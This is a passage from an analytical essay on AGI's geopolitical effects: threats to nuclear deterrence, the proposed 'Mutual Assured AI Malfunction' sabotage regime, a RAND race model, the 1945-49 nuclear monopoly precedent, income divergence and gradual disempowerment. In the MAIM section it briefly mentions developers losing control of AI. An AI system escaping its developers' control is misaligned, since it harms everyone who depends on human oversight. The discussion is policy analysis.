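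The other side would respond, perhaps by playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, jamming the sensors, or keeping its boats in defended waters near home. Fearon relays a suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, out of reach of any hostile navy. The United States tracked Soviet submarines fairly well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy takes this as evidence that one side can gain a temporary advantage, although even then the US Navy never came close to being able to sink all the Soviet submarines.

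Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which move between tunnels, bridges and camouflage nets. AI looks better suited to finding these. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and Beijing parades its launchers in public, which provides training data. If AI narrowed the search area, an attacker would also need fewer warheads to blanket it. But the countermeasures are cheap and don't require frontier AI. A country can hang nets over its roads, build decoy trucks, or drive the real ones faster.

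### Missile defence

A missile fired between the United States and Russia or China arrives in under 30 minutes, travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. The defender has to detect it, predict its path, tell it apart from decoys and hit it. AI could help with all of these, and perhaps design lighter interceptors too. Building the interceptors would still take years, and a rival could see the work and respond by adding missiles and decoys. Winter-Levy tells 80,000 Hours that the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's arsenal, but not Russia's.

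Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defence by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the defender can build more interceptors than the attacker can build missiles. Much of the price of aerospace hardware comes from engineering, paperwork and testing, which AI might do cheaply even without better robots.

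The example assumes a much larger saving than Pimpale predicts. Pimpale expects costs to fall roughly tenfold, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Even that may be hard to achieve. Research and overheads make up between about half and two-thirds of spending at the two launch companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, so eliminating them would cut costs only two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper components and production. Decoys make the defender's task harder still because they cost less than missiles.

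A perfect missile shield also wouldn't stop a bomb delivered another way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans by itself. Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields, and Fearon sees no reason why a desperate state couldn't smuggle small nuclear devices.

### Command systems

An attacker might prevent a launch without attacking the weapons themselves, by disrupting the network that detects an attack and passes on orders. This network includes satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI is already good at finding software vulnerabilities, and Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to disrupt the network. This method is also the hardest to assess from outside, because both the vulnerabilities and the defences are secret.

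Physical separation from outside networks helps, as do backup systems that run different software. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country no longer exists. Russia reportedly keeps a Soviet-era system, Perimeter, that can pass on launch authority if the country's leaders are dead.

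A successful cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still need to destroy its rival's weapons during the delay. It also couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, which might start a war.

### How sure would an attacker have to be?

These problems compound because an attacker has to solve all of them on the same day. If it must destroy 100 targets and has an independent 99% chance against each, its chance of destroying all of them is about 37% (0.99^100). At 99.9% per target, that rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation. In practice, the attacker wouldn't know these percentages because it can't rehearse the strike. A single successful deception could also make all of them wrong at once.

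Perhaps the leader wouldn't need to destroy every weapon. Many academic strategists think that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, since the remaining 10% could devastate the attacker. The US government, however, has long preferred to limit damage where it can, because it sees losing two cities as very different from losing 20. AI could make that approach more tempting, and a state that believed it could limit the damage might make threats it would not make today. Better sensors would not settle how much loss a leader would accept, because that is a political question.

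Speed also matters. In a slow build-up, a rival would see the satellites and interceptor factories and could add launchers or decoys in time. But it would not see improvements in how AI analysed the intelligence the leader already had. If AI suddenly made old satellite data far more revealing, the leader might know where its rival's launchers were before the rival realised anything had changed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take this possibility seriously, but expect doctrine, testing and political approval to lag well behind the technology.

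Deterrence therefore looks likely to survive a lead of a few months, and quite possibly a longer one. This judgement is weakest if an intelligence explosion produces years of military progress before rivals can react. Fearon replies that if we allow AGI any power consistent with physics, we can imagine endless threats and no sensible policy. That is a fair criticism of the method, but it doesn't rule out unforeseen weapons.

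Even a mistaken fear of AI could be dangerous. A state that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack may build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, or give its leaders less time to decide whether to launch. Horowitz (2026) suggests that states with more confidence in their retaliatory forces are less likely to build AI into those forces in ways that risk escalation at machine speed.

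Most countries have no second-strike nuclear force to deter an attack. Fearon expects AGI to help its first users seize territory from non-nuclear opponents, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Germany and Japan rely on American nuclear guarantees, which would offer little protection if the United States were the country threatening them. Some countries might build their own nuclear weapons, but according to an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, the most dangerous time is when a country is about to acquire one. The essay cites the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

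### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Rivals might prefer to stop an AGI project before it produced any weapons. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that this could become a system of deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates Mutual Assured Destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

The reasoning, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises it, is that a bid for superintelligence threatens rivals whether it succeeds or fails. The winner may dominate them, or the developers may lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to interfere, first perhaps by quietly corrupting training runs, then by launching cyberattacks on data centres, and as a last resort by bombing them. A state that expects this has less reason to make the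 bid.

Critics object that nobody would know when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable red line. AI improves gradually, and a training run for a dangerous system may look much like one for a commercial product. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that detection would be difficult. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that this ambiguous period before AGI may be more dangerous than AGI's arrival, because states will misjudge how close their rivals are to building it.

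The threat may also lack credibility. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questions whether sabotage could stop a project from progressing. Destroying a data centre would delay a project and cost it money, but copies of the model weights may be stored elsewhere, and the researchers would still know what they had learned. Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only before the leader had trained sufficiently capable systems. But that is when rivals would have the least evidence that the project was dangerous.

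Sabotage also risks escalation. A state that bombed American or Chinese data centres would be attacking a nuclear power. Even covert sabotage is risky, because the victim might blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. MAIM also depends on the nuclear deterrence described above. If the leader could disarm its rivals, it would have much less reason to fear their sabotage.

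Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics from the premise that no superpower would sit still while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. On their view states will threaten sabotage anyway, and the right measures could turn that impulse into a stable form of deterrence. The proposal includes a measure for each of the main worries:

- Greater transparency about data centres would help rivals see what was happening.
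- Agreed steps of escalation would make it clearer what would provoke a response.
- Building data centres far from cities would reduce the deaths if somebody attacked one.

The premise is plausible, and the strike on Iran shows that states sometimes attack a programme before it reaches the threshold. But Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Adversaries would also have to agree to transparency about data centres, which would reveal more about the number of chips than about a breakthrough in algorithms. A leading state would probably face the pressure MAIM describes, but it is much less clear that this pressure would be stable, and small countries with no means of sabotage could not help apply it.

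### RAND's model of the race

Whether states race to build AGI depends on how much they expect to gain from winning. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this as a game between two identical countries, exactly one of which will build AGI first. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace, or go faster and put less effort into reducing risk.

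The first country to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents such dangers as loss of control or war. The result turns on a single comparison:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) compared with c

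The left side is a country's average gain from accelerating while its rival doesn't. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the left side is 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff for these values.

| Its own choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 40 − c |
| Accelerated | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does (70 against 60, or 50 against 30). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 at the baseline pace. If c is 30, neither wants to accelerate alone, because it would get 50 instead of 60. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it will too, and both end up with 30. This is a coordination problem, and a way to verify each other's restraint could be enough to keep both at the baseline pace.

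That second, bad outcome depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates as much danger as two, so joining a rival that has already accelerated adds no further danger. Suppose instead that c were 30 when one country accelerated and 60 when both did. Staying at baseline against a reckless rival would give 10, and joining it would give 0. Caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues list the equal-danger assumption among those that future work could change.

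They also let the game run over many rounds, with a probability p that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round. Countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If both commit to a fixed pace until AGI arrives, restraint holds when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

C is a country's income per round when both are cautious, and F is its income per round when it alone accelerates. With the numbers above and c = 10, the second bracket is 10. Restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer, because C has to exceed F by a wider margin. That margin is only about 1.1 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, but it is 10 if the chance is 50%.

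The model doesn't estimate A, B or c, and it assumes that both sides agree on them. Aschenbrenner thinks losing the race could mean subjugation, which would make A − B enormous and a race almost unavoidable. If Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed loser remains safe from conquest, A − B is smaller and restraint is easier to sustain. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) likewise argues that the winner won't rule the world if deterrence survives, and that everyone is in danger if it fails.

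### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The closest precedent for an AGI monopoly is the four years in which the United States alone had nuclear weapons. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947, about 50 in mid-1948 and about 170 in mid-1949. A specialist team needed around two days to assemble each one, and in 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

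Some people nevertheless wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued in 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening war to make Moscow accept international control. President Truman's government did neither. Winter-Levy says in the 80,000 Hours interview that American leaders doubted the public would tolerate a pre-emptive attack, and didn't want to fight another war or be the aggressor. Many officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

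The American monopoly on nuclear weapons brought less influence than might be expected. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded with an airlift. Soviet leaders evidently doubted that the United States would use its bombs over such a dispute.

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly on its own terms. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country. The Security Council's permanent members could not veto punishments for violators. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up the veto. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and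 Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

Allies fared badly too. British scientists had helped to build the bomb, and wartime agreements promised further cooperation, but the US Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act, cut Britain off. In January 1947, Britain decided to build its own bomb. It tested one in 1952 and regained close nuclear cooperation with the United States in 1958. This is an uncomfortable precedent for middle powers that expect to share in an ally's AGI.

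The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project. Aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up the radioactive debris. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that some senior American officials needed further evidence before they believed the Soviets had tested a bomb.

A superintelligence would leave no such debris, so rivals might not learn that a monopoly had begun, and the leader might not learn that it had ended. Private companies also play a leading role in AI, whereas governments ran both early bomb programmes. The Modern War Institute adds that Hiroshima showed the bomb's power at once, while AI might take years to change a country's military and economy. That delay would give other countries time to respond.

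Two other differences favour the leader. A shortage of plutonium and enriched uranium kept the early American arsenal small, but a state with enough chips could run millions of copies of an AGI as soon as it had one. An AGI could also design its successor, which a bomb couldn't do, so four years of monopoly might put the leader much further ahead than the United States was in 1949.

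## What would happen to incomes in other countries?

A country can get much richer and still fall far behind. Suppose two economies start out equal and one, the follower, grows 5% a year for 20 years. It ends up 2.65 times its original size. If the leader's economy is then 100 times the size of the follower's, as in many runs of RAND's model, the follower's share of their combined output has fallen from half to about 1%.

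In absolute terms the follower has done very well. Its people can buy more food, medicine and electronics than before, however rich the leader is. Falling behind the leader would hurt them when both countries bid for things in fixed supply, such as well-placed land, because the richer country could usually outbid them. It would also weaken the follower's bargaining position and its ability to pay for its own defence.

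An absolute loss would be worse, because people could afford less than they can today. Whether AGI would cause one depends largely on wages, since most people live on what they earn from work rather than on income from assets.

### Why trade doesn't guarantee good wages

The usual reason for optimism is comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. If chips are scarce, an hour of an AI's time might earn $100 designing drugs. The company that owns the chips would rather use them for that and pay a foreign bookkeeper $20 an hour, even if the AI would keep better books. As chips become plentiful, however, the company runs out of work that earns $100 an hour, and competition pushes the price of an hour of AI work down towards the cost of providing it. If that cost is $1, the bookkeeper can't charge much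 more than $1 an hour.

Comparative advantage still holds at that point. The bookkeeper is better off selling an hour's work for $1 than not selling it, but may be much worse off than when it sold for $20. The principle is that trading is better than not trading, which doesn't rule out a fall in wages from one year to the next.

What $1 can buy matters just as much. If machines made everything cheaply, $1 might buy more than $20 used to. But some goods depend on inputs that machines can't easily make more of, and the owners of those inputs can keep charging for them.

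### What would stay scarce, and who owns it

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) considers the extreme case in which machines can fully replace workers and natural resources are the only other input. In the long run, wages then depend on the return to capital, and all the gains from higher productivity go to the owners of natural resources. In practice, several other things would also stay scarce, at least for a while.

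| Scarce input | Who mostly owns it | What could make it less valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Local households, companies and governments | Techniques that need less of it |
| Minerals and energy | States and companies where the deposits are, often with foreign investors | Substitutes and more efficient use |
| Factories | Companies around the world, most of them outside the United States | Robots that build more factories |
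| Human services | The people who provide them | Customers who accept machines, or too many people offering the same service |

People who have nothing else to sell own only the last of these. A mineral boom can raise a country's average income while most of its citizens receive little of the money.

Human services include care, teaching, live entertainment and other work that customers prefer a person to do. Wages for this work can rise even when productivity doesn't, because employers have to stop their staff from leaving for better-paid jobs (economists call this Baumol's cost disease). If AGI has eliminated the better-paid jobs, that pressure disappears. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), describes a model in which AI takes over work that people can do remotely.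 Wages rise at first, but may fall later as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs where the amount of equipment is fixed.

Most human services, apart from tourism, are also hard to export. A hairdresser in Manila, for example, can earn only what customers in Manila can pay.

### How a whole country could get poorer

Korinek and Stiglitz show how progress can make the world richer and a poor country poorer. They describe world output with a standard formula:

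Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (including the skills of educated workers), L is unskilled labour, and α is the share of income that goes to capital. The poor country owns no capital. It sells simple, labour-intensive goods to richer countries and buys consumer goods in return, so its income depends entirely on the wage for unskilled labour.

Now suppose somebody invents machines that take over some of the workers' tasks, which raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. If there are three units of capital for each unit of labour, world output rises by about 12%, but the wage falls by 7%. Higher output pushes the wage up, but workers' smaller share of it pushes the wage down by more. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, output would rise enough to lift the wage by about 5%. In general, a small increase in α lowers wages when

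K/L < e^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0.4, the threshold is about 5.3, in units where the machines are worth using whenever K/L is above 1. The model measures wages in consumer goods, so the 7% fall already allows for goods getting cheaper.

A rich country could in principle compensate its losing workers by taxing the winners. The poor country in the model has no winners to tax, so it would need transfers from abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a country that exports textiles to pay for food. If its people live close to subsistence, a fall in the price of textiles relative to food could push them below it.

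Workers may do better in the long run. More productive machines encourage people to invest in more machines, which can raise the demand for labour again. If labour is the only input that nobody can accumulate, Korinek and Stiglitz find that workers normally end up better off. But if land or minerals are also scarce, their owners may gain more than the whole economy does, leaving workers worse off. All of these results are theoretical, and they show that a country could lose without estimating how likely that is.

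Countries that depend on natural resources face a similar uncertainty. AI that makes engines and power grids more efficient could reduce demand for oil and make its exporters poorer, while building data centres and robots could make producers of rare earth metals rich.

Poor countries could also lose their best-tested route out of poverty, which is exporting manufactured goods. South Korea and Taiwan grew rich this way. Cheap labour attracted factories, exports paid for better machines, and workers and managers learned the skills to make harder products. More recently, catching up has become widespread. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, finds that poor countries in general have been catching up with rich ones since 2000. If robots do the work, cheap labour is no longer a reason to build a factory in Bangladesh. Barhoumi and colleagues report that experts at an IMF workshop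 in December 2025 expected some manufacturing and services to return to rich countries, and capital to move to places with reliable energy and clear regulation. The experts also expected less migration from poor countries to rich ones, which would presumably reduce the money migrants send home.

Finally, profits and tax revenue may go abroad. Suppose a hospital in Kenya pays its administrative staff $150,000 a year and replaces them with an American AI service that costs $100,000. The hospital saves $50,000, but the staff lose $150,000, and the American supplier collects $100,000 that used to stay in Kenya. Kenya as a whole gains only if the former staff find other work worth more than $100,000 a year. It would also lose income tax on the salaries, while the United States could tax the supplier's profits. Korinek and Stiglitz expect this problem to be common because digital services tend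 towards monopoly, with a few firms in powerful countries serving the world.

### What other countries could gain

Cheaper goods could outweigh a fall in wages. If a family spends half its income on food and the rest on goods whose prices AI cuts in half, its usual shopping would cost 25% less. If its wages fell by 20%, it could still buy about 7% more than before, but if they fell by 50%, it could buy a third less. Poor families spend much of their income on food, so they would benefit less unless AI made food cheaper as well.

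Cheap expertise could matter even more, particularly where experts are scarce. A village without a doctor would gain more from an AI doctor than a city full of specialists would. New vaccines and crop varieties developed with AI can also benefit people who never use it, although patents may keep prices high for years.

*The Next Great Divergence*, the United Nations Development Programme's overview of its December 2025 report on Asia and the Pacific, gives early examples of people benefiting from AI they didn't invent. In Mongolia, AI credit scoring has delivered more than $70 million in small loans to nearly 4,000 businesses. In northeast India, flood-forecasting systems have doubled the accuracy of predictions and give people more warning. These projects are small and use AI far weaker than AGI, but local people get most of the benefit.

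The share of AGI's value that local users keep would depend on competition between suppliers, as in Forethought's example of American AI and German factories. If several companies offered the Kenyan hospital equivalent services, the price might fall from $100,000 to $10,000, and Kenya could come out ahead even if the former staff found much less new work.

Even then, the gains might not stay local permanently. Forethought leaves open whether American companies could use their AI profits to buy up most of the world's factories and machines. A country could prevent this by restricting foreign ownership, but its citizens would miss out on the high prices American buyers offered.

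### What the IMF and UNDP estimate

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, estimate how much AI will add to each region's output over ten years. They begin with a benchmark increase in productivity and scale it for each region by three factors:

- Exposure is the share of jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do. It is about 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries.
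- Preparedness covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.
- Access is the availability of chips, data and AI technology. The main scenarios assume that every region has full access.

The factors multiply, so a country half as prepared as the benchmark and two-thirds as exposed gets a third of the benchmark productivity gain. Cerutti and colleagues feed these gains into a model of the world economy that includes trade, investment and government policy. The table shows how much larger each economy is after ten years than it would have been without AI, under a high and a low assumption about productivity.

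| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets, mainly Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets, mainly Asia and Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

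The United States gains twice as much as low-income countries, but this barely increases inequality between them. In the high case, the ratio of American to low-income output rises by less than 3% in a decade. If export restrictions or shortages halve access for poorer countries other than China, their gains fall by about one percentage point on average. Better preparation in those countries narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

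Every region gains in these results, but Cerutti and colleagues assume a positive productivity increase for every region, so the results aren't evidence against the losses that Korinek and Stiglitz describe. Their model has no unemployment or foreign ownership of companies, so it can't represent permanent job losses or profits that flow abroad. It also treats low exposure to AI only as a disadvantage. A country of farmers gains little from chatbots because they can't do farm work, but for the same reason they don't threaten the farmers' jobs. AGI with capable robots would expose those farmers too.

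UNDP is more optimistic about growth and more worried about inequality. *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), the press release for UNDP's report, suggests that AI could add around two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. Over ten years, that would make the region's economies about 22% larger than otherwise. In the IMF paper's high case, the gain is 3.5% for China and 3.0% for the other emerging Asian economies. In *The Next Great Divergence*, the slides presenting the report, UNDP's regional chief economist Schellekens (2025) acknowledges "huge uncertainty" about the size of such effects.

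Schellekens sorts the reasons for divergence into two gaps. The "capability gap" is that rich countries can use AI sooner. According to UNDP, about two in three people in some high-income countries already use AI tools, compared with roughly 5% in many low-income ones. In Asia and the Pacific, only one in four urban residents and fewer than one in five rural residents can use basic spreadsheet functions. The "vulnerability gap" is that poorer countries have less protection when things go wrong. Viet Nam and the Philippines, for instance, may have many displaced workers and not enough money to retrain them.

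Average incomes in the region already differ about 200-fold between the richest and poorest countries. An AGI monopoly could also produce extreme inequality between countries that are roughly equal today.

Neither estimate forecasts a world with AGI. Barhoumi and colleagues' scenarios come closer, since the workshop's participants had to assume that AI could do a wide range of cognitive and manual work by the early 2030s. They still expected poorer countries to grow over the following years, though by less than rich ones, and expected heavy job losses if adoption was fast. These were the opinions of about 50 people in group discussions and weren't based on a model.

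### The evidence from call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for early effects, because chatbots can do much of the work and poorer countries export a lot of it. Global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Of the company's 70 quarter-end readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. Revelio Labs notes that call centres had long given people in middle- and lower-income countries a reliable way into formal office work, so the decline narrows that route.

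Yet the Philippine outsourcing industry is still growing, as The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) points out. The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and brought in $40 billion. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, finds that employment in overseas call centres is still rising fast.

The figures differ partly because the Philippine total includes software, accounting and other office work as well as call centres. Companies may also be replacing their most expensive staff first and moving some of the remaining work to countries with lower wages. AI might help with the move, for example by translating or by guiding inexperienced staff through a difficult call. In that case, the Philippines could gain jobs while the world as a whole loses them.

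That gain would probably be temporary. An employer who moves work to Manila to save money has the same reason to give it to a machine once the machine is cheaper and good enough. But the 5.3% fall so far, over nearly three years, is much smaller than the collapse that the theory allows, and AI may not have been the only cause.

### Could whole countries become a permanent periphery?

People in Silicon Valley sometimes worry that AI will create a "permanent underclass" of workers with nothing to sell. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a 2026 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Leicht thinks this is more likely to happen to other countries than to Americans. Leicht grants for the sake of argument that AI keeps improving, that American developers collect most of the gains, and that the best AI comes to dominate both the economy and strategic competition. Americans who lose their jobs would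 still have votes, and their government could tax the companies, but people in countries without a frontier developer would have neither protection.

Leicht expects these countries to keep growing at something like today's pace while the leader grows much faster. They wouldn't become destitute, but what they earned from their machines and suits would buy an "ever-shrinking slice" of the world economy, and they would have no say in what the leader did with its power.

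Leicht thinks the most likely route there is protectionism. A middle power that fears dependence on American AI might first require its government to buy domestic systems, then put up barriers against foreign ones. Its companies would have to use worse AI and would lose customers to foreign competitors. To save them, the government would have to protect more and more of the economy. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later competed successfully abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. A country that shut itself off from an AI boom would fall further behind each year.

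This is a convincing account of how protection could spread from one industry to the next. It works best for industries where companies compete directly through their AI. In financial trading, for example, a slightly worse system may lose nearly every time. Second-best AI might be enough in other areas, such as medicine, where a correct diagnosis is just as useful even if an American hospital got it faster.

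The argument also depends on how far behind the second-best AI is. Leicht expects companies a few months behind the frontier to struggle as compute gets more expensive, and thinks Chinese developers may be giving up on open models. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer published its weights in November 2026, is evidence against both. If such models keep appearing, a country could reject American AI without falling years behind. An intelligence explosion inside one company or country could quickly leave the second-best AI much further behind.

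"Permanent" is the weakest part of the claim. Leicht argues that ageing middle powers lack the potential for rapid catch-up growth that South Korea once had. But a country that had missed an AI revolution would have an enormous amount to copy, and its ageing workforce would matter much less if machines did the work. Something would have to stop it from copying, such as export controls, secrecy, or a leading country that had already claimed the scarce resources. Without such a barrier, it might stay on the periphery for decades, but not necessarily for ever.

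Leicht suggests that other countries buy access to the best AI and specialise in things the AI economy depends on. The Netherlands has lithography machines, South Korea has memory chips, and Germany, Italy and Japan have skilled manufacturers. Leicht admits that none of these positions is permanent, since AI may eventually help the leader replace them. In the meantime, countries could invest what they earn from them in whatever comes next.

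This advice is mainly for middle powers. A poor country that sells shirts or call-center services has no comparable bottleneck, and opening its market to American AI wouldn't give it one. It would get cheaper goods and services, but it would still need exports to pay for them.

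## Would it matter who decides if everyone became richer?

Imagine a country called Valdia, where average income has risen from $8,000 a year to $80,000 after inflation. Every household can consult an AI doctor at any hour. The AI runs in data centres abroad, under a licence that the leading state renews each year. The leading state also makes most of Valdia's medicines and supplies the software that controls its air defences. Valdia holds free elections, nobody has invaded it, and the leading state has never refused to renew the licence.

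Many people would gladly accept this outcome, which is far better than the fall in wages that Korinek and Stiglitz think possible. But Valdians now need a foreign government's permission for much of what they value. They might object because the leading state could use its power against them, or because having that power over them might be wrong even if the state never used it against them.

### How a country could lose control without a conquest

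The leading state could attach conditions to the licence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes access to frontier AI as a privilege that the state producing it can withdraw within days, even from allies, as an American export order showed in June 2026. The leading state might ask Valdia to remove Chinese equipment from its phone networks one year and to drop a tax on foreign AI companies the next. Each demand would harm Valdia less than losing its doctors, so a sensible government would accept each one, even if it would have rejected them as a package.

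Something similar has already happened on a small scale. In 2024 the Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations as part of a deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion. G42 did well out of the deal, but the agreement also shows that a foreign company may change its other relationships to get access to American technology.

Valdian legislators may drop a bill without being asked if they expect the leading state to dislike it. This makes the loss of control hard to measure, because a year without disputes could mean that the two governments agree or that one fears the other.

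Valdia would find it even harder to refuse the leading state a military base or a mine if it also depended on that state for defence. Suppliers of weapons have long attached conditions to them, but a tank keeps working for a while after its supplier objects, whereas air defences that need a foreign server could stop working the same day.

Somebody also has to decide what the AI will refuse to do. Suppose Valdia's parliament legalises assisted dying, but the leading state forbids AI doctors to take part. With few human doctors left, the new law would have little effect. An AI teacher might likewise follow foreign rules on how to describe a border dispute. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) argues that most of the world already has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. A summary of the essay, *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World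 Behind* (Newsroom America, 2026), says the decisions made elsewhere include whose values the models reflect and which languages they support. The United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10%, and all other countries 18%.

Every country relies on others for something, so dependence alone doesn't prove that a country has lost its sovereignty. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats sovereignty as choosing which parts of AI to control and which dependencies to accept. On that view, a good test is whether Valdia could switch to another supplier within a year at a tolerable cost. If it could, its dependence is still a choice, but if switching would close its hospitals, having chosen the supplier in the first place no longer gives it much control.

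### When governments no longer need their people

Valdia's own government might also become less responsive to Valdians. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep a state serving their interests. One is explicit influence, mainly voting. The other is the state's need for people to work, pay taxes, fight and run its offices. This need has given governments reason to provide schools and extend political rights, and it restrains even dictators, whose police might refuse to fire on a crowd.

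AI could take over all of these jobs without anybody planning to seize power. Each ministry would automate because it was cheaper, and countries that held back would fall behind their rivals. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and interpret the laws, and they would lose less by ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which even basic needs are hard to meet. They compare the cultural effects of relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever of making and sharing traditional art but remain marginal in the countries where they live.

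*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a related argument based on oil states. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people, because it doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine expect a stronger effect on governments that live on taxes from AI companies, since oil runs out and still takes some people to extract.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway did better than either, and its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per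 citizen.

Resource income evidently doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Drago and Laine draw two lessons from the exceptions. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, so countries should strengthen their institutions before AGI arrives. Rulers of Gulf states such as Oman built welfare states partly because they feared revolt. A ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones might not need to fear one.

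### Which of these arguments apply between countries?

The leading state has never relied on Valdians to pay its taxes or serve in its army, as it relies on its own citizens. But it may need Valdia's market, minerals, factories or military bases, and Valdia's government can bargain with those. The central step of the argument about citizens therefore applies to countries too. When AI replaces something a powerful state needs from other countries, they lose leverage over it.

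Foreigners wouldn't have the protection that voting gives citizens, as Leicht's argument about a permanent periphery implies. Democracies spend heavily on retired people, who produce little but vote in large numbers. This is a good reason to doubt that a democratic government would abandon its own citizens as soon as they stopped working, but it doesn't apply to foreigners. Drago and Laine expect governments to struggle to extend a basic income to non-citizens, and think the result could resemble a "global caste system" based on country of birth. Emigration would also be less of an escape, because countries admit many immigrants for the work they do.

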